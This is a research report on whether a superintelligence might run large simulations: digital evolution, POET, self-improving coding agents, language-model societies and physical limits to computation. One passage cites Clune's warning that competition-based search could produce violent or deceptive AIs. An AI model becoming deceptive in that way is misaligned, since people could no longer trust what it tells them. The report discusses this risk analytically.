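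Even so, change slowed. The experiment's design was partly responsible, because the newest winner is one of ten opponents in round ten but only one of a hundred in round 100. More surprisingly, the programs in 96 separate runs became more alike in how they fought, though not in their code. The tendency was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. If something similar happened to evolved civilizations, a superintelligence could learn from fewer histories how its rivals were likely to behave.

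A superintelligent AI might also be able to skip some of the runs. A simple statistical model given only a program's code could explain 46% of the variation in how versatile the programs were. Measuring versatility directly took 317 simulated battles per program.

Nobody has built an artificial world in which evolution keeps going as it did on Earth instead of levelling off. Estimates of how much computation a re-run of evolution would take assume that it will keep going if the AI simulates enough neurons for long enough. But running Tierra on a planetary computer might only produce a very large number of copies of Tierra that also stagnate. A complete copy of the early Earth would presumably not level off, but a simplified one might, and the AI would then have to add detail, and therefore computation, until evolution kept going.

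### Whether digital organisms matter morally

The organisms in these worlds are extremely simple, although the words "parasite", "host" and "cheater" make the worlds sound cruel. If suffering requires anything like a nervous system, these organisms don't suffer. A Tierran parasite has 45 instructions, while a nematode has about 300 neurons. Simulating one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron for 40 minutes takes as many operations as the longest run of Tierra took instructions. Each instruction takes the real computer several operations, but even at a hundred operations per instruction, the run would be equivalent to simulating one neuron for less than three days. A run of *Computational Life* with all 131,072 programs took at most about nine trillion steps, equivalent to simulating one neuron for 83 days.

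Digital organisms could have moral status even if they cannot suffer. Thiel, Bergmann and Grey (2003) noted in *A case for investigating the ethics of artificial life* that some environmental ethicists already gave moral standing to living things that cannot feel, but that hardly anyone had asked whether this extended to digital ones. They wanted computer scientists and philosophers to draw up ethical guidelines together.

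Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* that people readily kill bacteria with antibiotics but would probably hesitate to wipe out microbes found on another planet. If they would hesitate because such life would be complex, unique and remarkable in itself, some artificial life might deserve protection for the same reason. On this view, deleting a digital ecosystem could be a loss even if nothing in it felt anything. That loss would not add to suffering, so it has no bearing on whether such experiments are an s-risk.

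*Ethical Biological Naturalism and the Case Against Moral Status for AIs* (Practical Ethics, 2023) presents an opposing view. It rejects substrate-independence and holds that only conscious beings have moral status, so digital organisms would have none no matter how far they evolved.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also argue that people who create artificial beings capable of being harmed may owe them more than a stranger would, as parents do their children. They suggest that moral status might come in degrees, and they recommend not creating AIs if it is unclear whether they would deserve the same consideration as humans. Artificial-life researchers can easily follow that advice for now, because their organisms are nowhere near the unclear cases. But a superintelligence that re-ran evolution all the way to intelligence could not follow it, because organisms that started out as simple as Ray's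 and changed a little in each generation would have to pass through the unclear cases.

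## Algorithms that generate their own environments and learners

Evolution in Avida levelled off once programs could perform all nine rewarded functions, because its designers had set a fixed list of problems. An algorithm could instead keep inventing new problems as its learners solve the old ones. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed creating AI this way. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start with simple learners and end with an AI at least as intelligent as a human, without anyone designing the parts that make it intelligent.

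### Clune's proposal

Most AI researchers in 2019 followed what Clune calls the manual approach. They invented the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assumed somebody would later combine them. An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) would instead use an outer search to jointly improve the learner's neural network architecture, its rule for learning from experience, and the environments in which it learns. Evolution similarly produced brains that learn during an animal's life, while species kept creating opportunities for one another, as gazelles did for cheetahs.

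Clune considers the environments the hardest part, because rewarding intelligence directly would not work. Selecting bacteria by IQ test would not make them more intelligent, since they would all score zero. Rewarding progress toward a goal can also steer a search away from the steps needed to reach it. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and paying engineers to heat food ever faster would not have led to it. Clune therefore prefers an open-ended search that keeps producing varied challenges, and expects general intelligence to appear eventually as the solution to one of them.

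Clune did not estimate how many operations this would take. An AI-GA would need extraordinary amounts of computation by 2019 standards, but the aim is to avoid needing a planet-sized computer by copying only what made evolution succeed. Clune predicted that this would cut the computation by orders of magnitude. He also thought an AI-GA was more likely than the manual approach to produce general AI first, though he was highly uncertain.

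One argument for these algorithms is that evolution is the only method we know can work, because it already has. But one success on Earth does not show that a second attempt would probably succeed, and the same is true of re-running evolution.

A superintelligence would not need an AI-GA to obtain intelligence, but Clune gives other reasons to run one. It could show which conditions intelligence needs and how often it emerges when they are present. Different runs could also produce very different minds, with "entire alien histories and cultures" to study. An AI might re-run evolution for much the same reasons, but an AI-GA might take far less computation.

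### POET's walkers and obstacle courses

Clune and others had already built a small system that generates its own environments, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019). POET pairs simulated two-legged robots with obstacle courses that can have gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A neural network drives each robot's hips and knees using 24 inputs, such as joint angles and distances to obstacles. The robot gains points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting or straining its motors. If it falls, it gets −100 points and the attempt ends. It passes if it reaches the end with at least 230 points.

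POET begins with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

- **Changing the courses.** POET takes courses on which the walker scores at least 200 and makes 512 altered copies, for example with taller stumps. It considers only copies on which a walker scores between 50 and 300, so that they are neither too hard nor too easy, and gives priority to the most unusual. When there are more than 20 active courses, it removes the oldest.
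- **Training the walkers.** For each course, POET makes 512 copies of the walker's network with small random changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. It tries each copy on the course and moves the original network towards the copies that did well.
- **Transferring walkers.** POET regularly tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, it takes over the course.

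The training step follows the formula

new weights = old weights + α × (E₁ε₁ + E₂ε₂ + … + Eₙεₙ) / (nσ)

Here n is the number of copies and Eᵢ is the score of copy i. Each εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, with a typical size of 1. The weights of copy i differ from the old weights by σεᵢ, so σ sets the size of the random changes. α controls how much the update changes the original network's weights.

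When POET tested walkers from other courses on a given course, one of them replaced the current walker about half the time. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to move without fully standing up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy learned to stand and jump. When the copy returned to the flat course, it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and it did not learn to stand when Wang and colleagues trained it for 3,000 more iterations without transfers.

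To test whether the detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had generated and solved, with five attempts at each. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, all far below the pass mark. The walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling.

Wang and colleagues also trained walkers on an easy course that gradually got harder until it matched the target, using as much training as POET had. This often worked for the easier targets but not for the harder ones. In three runs of POET without transfers, no walker solved a course in the hardest category.

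These comparisons are evidence that indirect routes help, but Wang and colleagues chose the courses from POET's successes. POET might not solve a course that somebody else picked, and a different training method might solve POET's courses directly. POET would also level off eventually. Clune points out that its courses can never include a door or a game of chess, and suggests using neural networks to generate environments of any kind.

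The largest POET runs had up to 20 active courses and lasted up to 25,200 iterations. With 512 altered walkers per course in each iteration, a run produced up to about 258 million, most of which POET tried once and discarded.

### Language models in place of random mutation

Small random changes work well on a neural network's weights because they usually change its behaviour only a little, but most random edits to an ordinary computer program break something. A language model trained on code can suggest edits that make sense. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to Evolution through Large Models, a method that used language models to mutate programs. Later systems also used language models for part of the selection, to judge which new tasks were interesting.

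In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to improve the program that controlled it. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an imagined AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent could be picked. The chosen agent examines records of its past performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the result on coding tasks. It discards agents that can no longer edit code and keeps the rest, even if they are worse than their parents.

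After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, which tests the ability to change existing software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. They improved less when Zhang and colleagues always used the original agent to make the changes, or kept only the latest version. The best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors that scored worse than their parents, much as some of Avida's successes depended on harmful mutations.

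All the agents used the same language model for coding, with different tools and instructions. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work.

Later systems search more efficiently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), takes account of how well an agent's descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) guides each edit by comparing several agents' attempts at the same task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% for two later systems on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The two systems used different language models, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better searching.

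Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, also let the system rewrite its procedure for proposing improvements. Its accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose to 71% from zero, where it had started because it gave answers in the wrong format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine typically stayed at zero, and a version adapted by hand for the task reached 59%. The improvement procedures that hyperagents developed for reviewing papers and training robots also helped with grading mathematics. But Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

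Other work reaches similar conclusions. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a system called AIDE² ran unsupervised for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself, but nobody has shown that the later versions were better at making improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

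Some automated searches now change more than the code around a model. *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the startup Recursive Superintelligence used an automated research system to help build a new language model, Flint. The system proposed and tested ideas, worked on the training data and searched for the model's architecture. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that a small team of people and agents built the model from scratch in under four months. This kind of search is closer to Clune's proposal because it can change the network that does the learning.

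### Whether superintelligence requires open-ended search

If open-ended search were the only route to superintelligence, humans might have to create large populations of candidate minds to get there. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that any such AI must be open-ended, in a sense that depends on an observer. Let L(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting what the system will produce at time T, after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable:

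- Novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnable: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

There is always something further ahead that is harder to predict, but seeing more of the past makes it easier to predict. A television showing random static doesn't meet the first condition, because once you know the statistics of the static, later static is no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it doesn't meet the second, because the earlier channels don't help you predict the next one.

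Hughes and colleagues say that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that data. They expected progress from scaling up such training to level off soon. They argue that a superhuman AI would have to make discoveries, test them and build on the results, as scientists do. They grant that a dataset sufficient to train one could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance.

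Models trained mainly on human data have kept improving since then. Huxiu reports that GPT-5.6 scored 57.9% on OpenAI's tests of how well a model can contribute to AI research, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published all the tasks or how it weights them. This progress counts against the idea that a very capable AI has to come from a process like POET's, in which environments and learners develop together. It does not refute a forecast about fixed datasets alone, because AI companies also train these models by trial and error on tasks.

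Under the definition, an AI could also be superhuman without being open-ended to us. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that if its discoveries became too complex for anyone to follow, they would no longer be learnable for human observers. And even if a superintelligence must be open-ended, it could meet the definition by doing research, without evolving any creatures.

### Candidate minds as a by-product

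An AI-GA would search by creating, testing and discarding large numbers of learners. If a later search ran as many trials as POET, and each trial were an hour in the life of a conscious mind, a single run would contain about 29,000 years of experience. A search needs fewer trials if its guesses are better, and the Darwin Gödel Machine made only 80 new agents per run. A superintelligence that understood minds well might need few candidates to design a particular mind, but would need many to learn what an undirected search tends to produce.

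In the 2019 paper, Clune raises the possibility that such algorithms could cause suffering, while admitting that discussing this is risky for an AI researcher's career. Clune thinks sufficiently complex artificial agents could have feelings, and that evolution caused "untold amounts of suffering" in animals on the way to human intelligence. Clune leaves open whether creating such suffering would be ethical if it helped to produce AI, and whether society should ban algorithms that cause it. Clune also warns that a search based on violent competition could produce violent or deceptive AIs, and that its designers might not realize until afterwards that they had created sentient life. Clune still concludes that the benefits of the research outweigh the risks.

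### Whether a negative reward is pain

The walker in POET has no way to feel the −100 penalty for falling, because the reward is not among its network's 24 inputs and the attempt ends as soon as it falls. POET uses the score afterwards to decide how to adjust the network's weights. In this respect, the penalty is more like an animal's failure to reproduce than like the pain that helps an animal avoid injury.

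The minus sign makes no difference either, because POET adjusts a network using only the ranking of its altered copies. If Wang and colleagues had added 1,000 points to every final score and raised the thresholds to match, almost every fall would have ended with a positive score, and the walkers would have learned exactly the same behaviour.

The question is harder for agents that learn from rewards while they are running. Many of them predict how much reward they will get and learn from the error, which is the actual reward minus the predicted one. An agent that expects 10 points and gets 4 has a positive reward but a negative error, while one that expects −100 and gets −50 has a negative reward but a positive error. Only the second agent is in pain if pain is negative reward, but only the first is if pain is negative error.

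People who define pain by its role in an agent might count one of these signals as a simple form of pain, because both can teach the agent to avoid something. Others reply that a thermostat also corrects errors, and that pain must at least affect the agent more widely, such as by taking over its attention, interrupting its pursuit of other goals and leaving it wary afterwards. On views that tie consciousness to biology or to the physical structure of the hardware, even these wider effects would not be enough for pain in an ordinary computer.

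Passing the tests that researchers use for pain in insects would not show that a program feels pain. A programmer could easily write a simple agent that detects damage, weighs it against a reward and learns to avoid it. In an insect, this behaviour is evidence of pain partly because insects have nervous systems and share a distant ancestry with animals that we know feel pain. It is much weaker evidence in a program that somebody wrote to behave that way.

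On almost any view, POET's walkers are unlikely to be able to suffer. Each network has no memory of its own from one moment to the next and has 84 artificial neurons besides its inputs, compared with about 300 real neurons in a nematode. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine are much more complex, but they receive a low test score as information to read. The search provides no evidence about whether the language model behind them has any experiences. There is no settled evidence that any of these systems can suffer.

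A more advanced AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) could unintentionally produce learners that are better candidates for suffering. Clune describes networks that learn how to learn, some with artificial neurons that can speed up or slow down learning elsewhere in the network. If learners that reacted strongly to damage did better, the search could favour an internal damage signal that directed their attention, changed their plans and stayed in their memory. On the view that pain is defined by its role, those learners might suffer even if their designer had used only positive rewards.

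## Societies of language-model agents

A program can predict what people will do, without copying brains or evolving minds, by giving a language model a description of a person and a situation and having it generate the person's response. The model has learned a great deal about human behaviour from text that people wrote. Since 2023, researchers have filled simulated towns and social networks with characters controlled by language models and compared some of them with real people. The results give some idea of how much detail an experiment on a simulated population needs.

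### A town of 25 agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town called Smallville, where 25 characters cook breakfast, go to work and chat. All of them use the same language model, a version of ChatGPT, and differ only in the one-paragraph description the researchers wrote for each and in what happens to them afterwards.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the program cannot show it an agent's whole life. Instead, it records everything the agent does and sees in plain English, and scores these memories whenever the agent has to act:

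score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the program last used the memory, so after a week it is down to 43% of its original value. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 to 10, with cleaning a room rated 2 and asking someone on a date rated 8. Relevance measures how similar the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program puts all three on a scale from 0 to 1, adds them up and shows the model the memories with the highest scores.

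Two or three times a day, the program also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from the agent's latest 100 memories, such as that a student is dedicated to his research. Park and colleagues call this reflection. The program stores these conclusions as memories, so later reflections can build on them. The model also plans the agent's day, first in five to eight steps, then by the hour, and finally in periods of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a student called Klaus would eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one.

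Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 she had invited came. In a separate test, 100 people judged the agents' answers to interview questions more believable than answers that paid workers had written in character. But believable behaviour may differ from what real people would do. The agents were too polite, for example, and Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it had nothing to do with her interests.

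### Larger societies

In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera put from 10 to more than 1,000 agents into the video game *Minecraft*. Each agent has ten modules that run simultaneously and handle tasks such as talking and setting goals. A central module makes the main decisions and passes them to the others, so that the agent's actions are more likely to match what it says. The agents took on specialized roles, followed and changed collective rules, and spread religious ideas.

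Small errors can build up in such a society. If an agent says it is eating a bagel when it isn't, it may later conclude that it doesn't need food, and other agents may act on its false statements. Like the evolved worlds described earlier, these societies levelled off. In four-hour runs, 49 agents collected about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 kinds of item and then found almost nothing new.

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a social network with a million agents. The run covered only three simulated hours, divided into 60 steps. An ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active at each step, so about 55% of the million never did anything. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a design for a population a thousand times larger.

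The number of agents can affect the result. When Yang and colleagues showed false posts to 100 agents, starting a post with a dislike made no difference to how the agents responded. With 10,000 agents, posts that started with a dislike attracted noticeably more disagreement.

In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 agents jobs, money, friends and a city to move around in. Each agent had about 490 interactions a day, of which about 466 were lookups of information about the city and nine were messages to other agents. In a smaller test based on Hurricane Dorian, which reached the southeastern United States in 2019, the share of agents who travelled fell from 70–90% to about 30% and then recovered, a pattern similar to real travel data. In another test, a basic income of $1,000 a month raised the agents' spending and lowered their scores on a depression questionnaire,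 as in a real trial in Texas.

Companies are also interested in these methods. In *CityReal*, a project of the Toyota subsidiary Woven by Toyota, Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026) simulated 3,000 residents of Tokyo. They suggest that planners could use such a system to estimate crowding and shop visits. *GATSim* (2025) lists other research uses, including opinion polling, financial markets and crisis management.

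### A thousand real people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026) reports the most careful comparison with real individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 used some information about each participant to predict answers it had not seen.

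| Method | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Statistical model trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
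| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers predicted correctly. On that scale, a language model given interviews and surveys now scores 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 75% and 100% each method closes. Interviews and surveys together close two-thirds of it, while demographic facts close about a twentieth.

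A program can predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, because both sets of a person's answers contain some chance variation. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, two of their answers will agree 82% of the time. A program that always predicted the usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words on average, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The shortened interviews still provided about three-quarters of the full interviews' improvement over demographic facts.

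### Where the simulations go wrong

The simulated participants were too similar to one another. When they were based only on demographic facts, the standard deviation of their answers was 70% of that of the real participants' answers. Using interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. The simulated participants' answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated. The average correlation was 0.36 with demographic facts and 0.21 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.12 among the real participants.

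Park and colleagues tested for stereotyping by checking whether the model's predictions were closer to participants' real answers or to a stereotype, meaning predictions based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Given short descriptions that participants had written of themselves, the model made predictions that were closer to the stereotype by about 16 percentage points. With interviews and surveys instead, its predictions were closer to the real answers by about 4 points.

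The simulations also exaggerated experimental effects. The real and simulated participants took part in five published psychology experiments, on topics such as how someone's intentions affect how much others blame them. When given interviews and surveys, the model predicted fairly well which effects would be larger, but the typical effect was 4.9 times too large. When given only demographic facts, it was 8.2 times too large. Because the number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, a researcher who relied on an estimate 4.9 times too large would recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the participants needed.

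Too little variety in the simulated answers explains part of the exaggeration. Psychologists measure these effects in standard deviations, so if the simulated answers have 70% of the real spread, the same difference between groups looks about 1.4 times as large. Most of the exaggeration must have other causes.

The language model did worst at predicting choices in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. When it was given interviews and surveys, its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Even with the interviews and surveys, the simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most money.

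Small changes in wording can greatly affect how agents behave. In Smallville, agents walked in on one another in a single-person bathroom because the program called it a "dorm bathroom", which suggested room for several. When Bougie and colleagues added sentences about their Tokyo agents' tendencies, such as how much they like to explore, the difference between the agents' use of time and the results of a national survey became about 40 times smaller. This shows how much the instructions matter, but it is not a successful prediction, because the researchers had chosen the sentences to match known statistics. Predictions of survey answers may be less sensitive to wording. When Park and colleagues tried different instructions for 64 of their participants, accuracy did not change.

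A simulation can also look accurate because the language model has read about the results. One Smallville agent said that her neighbour, named Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*. The hurricane and basic-income tests have the same weakness, because the model may have read about the storm or similar trials. One of the five psychology experiments tested whether people are more willing to harm others they see as less than human. The published study had reported an effect, but the real participants showed almost none. The model given demographic facts still produced one, perhaps because it had read the study or because it generally exaggerates.

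Such leakage is less of a concern for the individual survey predictions. Park and colleagues have not published the interviews, and memorizing national survey results would not show a model how a particular person answered.

There is less evidence about how well these methods predict new events. Bougie and colleagues simulated how rain would change the crowds in part of Tokyo, but did not check the result against real crowds on a rainy day. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a model on survey questions left out of its training. On average, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. This was a small improvement on assuming that every group answered like the country as a whole, which gave an error of 5.6%.

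Park and colleagues cite evidence that language models can sometimes predict the results of experiments they have not seen. They also cite a 2026 Pew Research Center report titled "Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really".

### What a simulated day costs

Bougie and colleagues compared six city simulators that used the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini. Simulating one agent for one day used between 14,000 and 70,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and cost between a third of a cent and 2.4 cents. CityReal, one of the six, cost about 0.7 cents. At that rate, simulating a town of 10,000 people for a year would cost about $25,000.

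Running Smallville's 25 agents for two days cost thousands of dollars, or at least $40 per agent per day if the total was $2,000. In 2026 the same design cost 2.4 cents and was still the most expensive of the six simulators, so most of the fall in price came from cheaper language models.

A language model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.4-mini, so the table uses an assumed range of 10 billion to 100 billion weights per token. It compares the computation needed for CityReal's roughly 20,000 tokens a day with Bostrom's estimates for a brain and with the detailed simulation of a mouse cortex on Fugaku.

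| How the program simulates the person | Operations per simulated day |
|---|---|
| Language-model agent in CityReal | 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 |
| Whole brain, Bostrom's estimates | 9 × 10^18 to 9 × 10^21 |
| Whole brain, as detailed as the mouse cortex | 2 × 10^26 |

By Bostrom's estimates, simulating a brain for a day would take between about 2,000 and 20 million times as many operations as CityReal uses to simulate one agent for a day. These figures leave out the operations needed to train the language model, but a superintelligence would have to train it only once. People disagree about whether these agents feel anything, and Saad thinks it is unclear whether machine-learning systems like today's are suitable for consciousness.

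Researchers have found several ways to use even less computation:

- In *MobileCity* (2025), the language model only picks from a list of possible actions, and agents exchange memories without writing out a conversation. It was the cheapest of the six simulators, but Bougie and colleagues found its rush hours unrealistically sharp.
- *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) uses a language model for only some of the users of a social network. Simulating how one item spread on the Chinese platform Weibo took half a million tokens, compared with nearly nine million for AgentSociety.
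- *GenWorld* (2026) works out a table of likely choices in advance, and each agent then draws its decisions from the table. If 200,000 agents each make 96 decisions a day, the table replaces about 19 million calls to a language model. An ordinary desktop processor could do that many lookups in about ten seconds, not counting the work of simulating the city.

### How much detail useful predictions need

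If a language model can predict most of someone's survey answers from about 1,300 words, a superintelligence probably would not need to copy people's brains to find out what a population thinks. It might not need to simulate individuals at all. In the study by Park and colleagues, the statistical model did almost as well without simulating anyone as Claude Opus 5.5 did with its best prediction. Bougie and colleagues tried to predict which of five levels of well-being 1,200 Japanese survey respondents had reported. Their agents first lived through three simulated weeks and scored 0.43, where 1 is perfect, while an ordinary statistical model scored 0.45, so for questions like these, simulating Bostrom's trillions of conscious test subjects would waste computation.

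The failures are weaker evidence that an AI would need a more detailed simulation. In the games for money, participants made similar choices two weeks apart, so something fairly stable about them affected how they played, and the language model didn't capture it. A simulation of their brains might. But Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, which would give the model better information without making the simulation more detailed. Nobody can yet simulate a particular person's brain, so the two approaches can't be compared.

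Predictions over long periods might require more detail. Smallville ran for two simulated days and CityReal for two months, while a replay of the years 1500 to 1900 would cover four centuries. Mistakes like the imaginary bagel could accumulate. An AI could correct a simulation of real history using surviving records, but it would have no records of a world where Britain's coal lay too deep to mine.

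Language models can imitate people with little computation because people have written so much about themselves. A superintelligence that wanted to predict an alien species it had never encountered would have no such text to learn from, so it might have to start with detailed simulations.

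## How many minds the experiments could hold

The number of minds an AI could simulate depends first on its computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the world's AI chips together matched more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so the world's chips could perform about 3 × 10^22 per second. A planetary computer, at 10^42, would be about 30 billion billion times as fast.

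### Engineering guesses and physical limits

Bostrom took the figure of 10^42, an engineering guess, from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury. He also cites Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second, not counting its cooling and power supply. A block of these cubes with sides 100 kilometres long would reach 10^42. A large planet contains far more matter than that, and heat is a harder problem than the supply of matter.

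Vazza's calculation used the minimum heat that a computer releases when it erases a bit, kT ln 2 joules. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) puts this at 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at about room temperature, and thirty times less at 10 degrees above absolute zero. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the planetary computer would give off about 3 × 10^21 watts, or 17,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A solid ball the size of Jupiter would have to glow at about 700 °C to get rid of that much heat. The builders would have to spread the computer over a much larger area or erase fewer bits.

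They would also need much better chips. The 15 million H100 equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, and at that efficiency a planetary computer would use nearly 900 times the Sun's total power output.

A computer built around a whole star could be faster. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) derives the maximum number of bits per second that a shell of machines around a star could erase:

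(4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

L is the star's power output, T is the temperature of the machines and T* is the temperature of the star. For machines near room temperature around the Sun, *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives a limit of about 10^47 per second. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) gives 10^49 for very large, cold shells. But cold machines need enormous radiators, and Garrett notes that doubling a complete shell's output takes sixteen times as much mass.

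These limits are in bit operations, while estimates for brains are in arithmetic operations. An ordinary chip can need a thousand or more bit operations to multiply two numbers. If each arithmetic operation takes a thousand bit operations, the room-temperature shell could do 10^44 arithmetic operations per second, a hundred times as many as the planetary computer.

The heat limit applies only to erasing information. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a computer can in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information and need not release heat. It would still have to erase its errors, which does release heat.

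Lloyd also derives a limit from quantum mechanics, which applies to reversible computers too. A system with energy E can do at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could do the 5 × 10^50 operations per second that Bostrom cites, about 500 million times as many as the planetary computer. But its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees. Even with only one error in 10 billion operations, correcting the errors would take slightly more power than the Sun gives off. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with about one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could do 10^40 operations per second.

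*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's limit a thousandfold for parallel operations and a billionfold for sequential ones. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) points out that such limits have moved by orders of magnitude in both directions. For example, physicists once thought the Sun drew its energy from gravitational contraction, but fusion supplies more than a hundred times as much as contraction could.

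### Minds per star and in the reachable universe

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes 10^42 operations per second for each star and at most about 10^17 for each human brain, so one star could support about 10^25 minds at once. Sotala and Gloor cite this figure to explain how large an s-risk could be. Bostrom counts about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which gives 10^38 human lives per century.

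Bostrom's later book estimates the computation possible with all the resources a civilization from Earth could reach. According to *Superintelligence 8*, another of the reading group's summaries, those resources would allow at least 10^85 operations, equivalent to 10^58 human lives. That is 10^27 operations per life, or about 3 × 10^17 per second for a century. The figure of 10^58 is the total number of lives over the whole future, while 10^25 is the number of minds that could run at one moment on computers around one star.

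The total might be larger if the AI waited. Garrett describes a proposal by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković that a civilization could lie dormant until the universe is colder, when each joule would erase more bits. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel dispute this, arguing that the universe already has plenty of places to dispose of waste entropy, so the same computation need not take more energy now than later.

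### The experiments on one scale

The table assumes that each experiment has a whole planetary computer to itself. The numbers of lives and runs are this report's own calculations, not published estimates. They use Bostrom's range of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for a human brain, the corrected figures for the computation needed to replay history and re-run evolution, and the earlier estimates of how many animals have lived. The first two rows are versions of Bostrom's psychology experiment in which a trillion people each live for one simulated year.

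| Experiment | Lives in one run | Time for one run | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion language-model agents | 10^12, or none if the agents are not conscious | 0.2 to 2 trillionths of a second | 2 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^20 |
| A trillion people with detailed brains | 10^12 | 3 billionths to 3 millionths of a second | 10^13 to 10^16 |
| Replay of human history | 10^11 | 15 billionths to 15 millionths of a second | 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^15 |
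| Evolution, very simple neurons | 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^30 | 5 minutes | 100,000 |
| Evolution, Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^30 | 4 days | 80 |
| Evolution, many compartments per neuron | 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^30 | 12 to 120 years | 0.008 to 0.08 |

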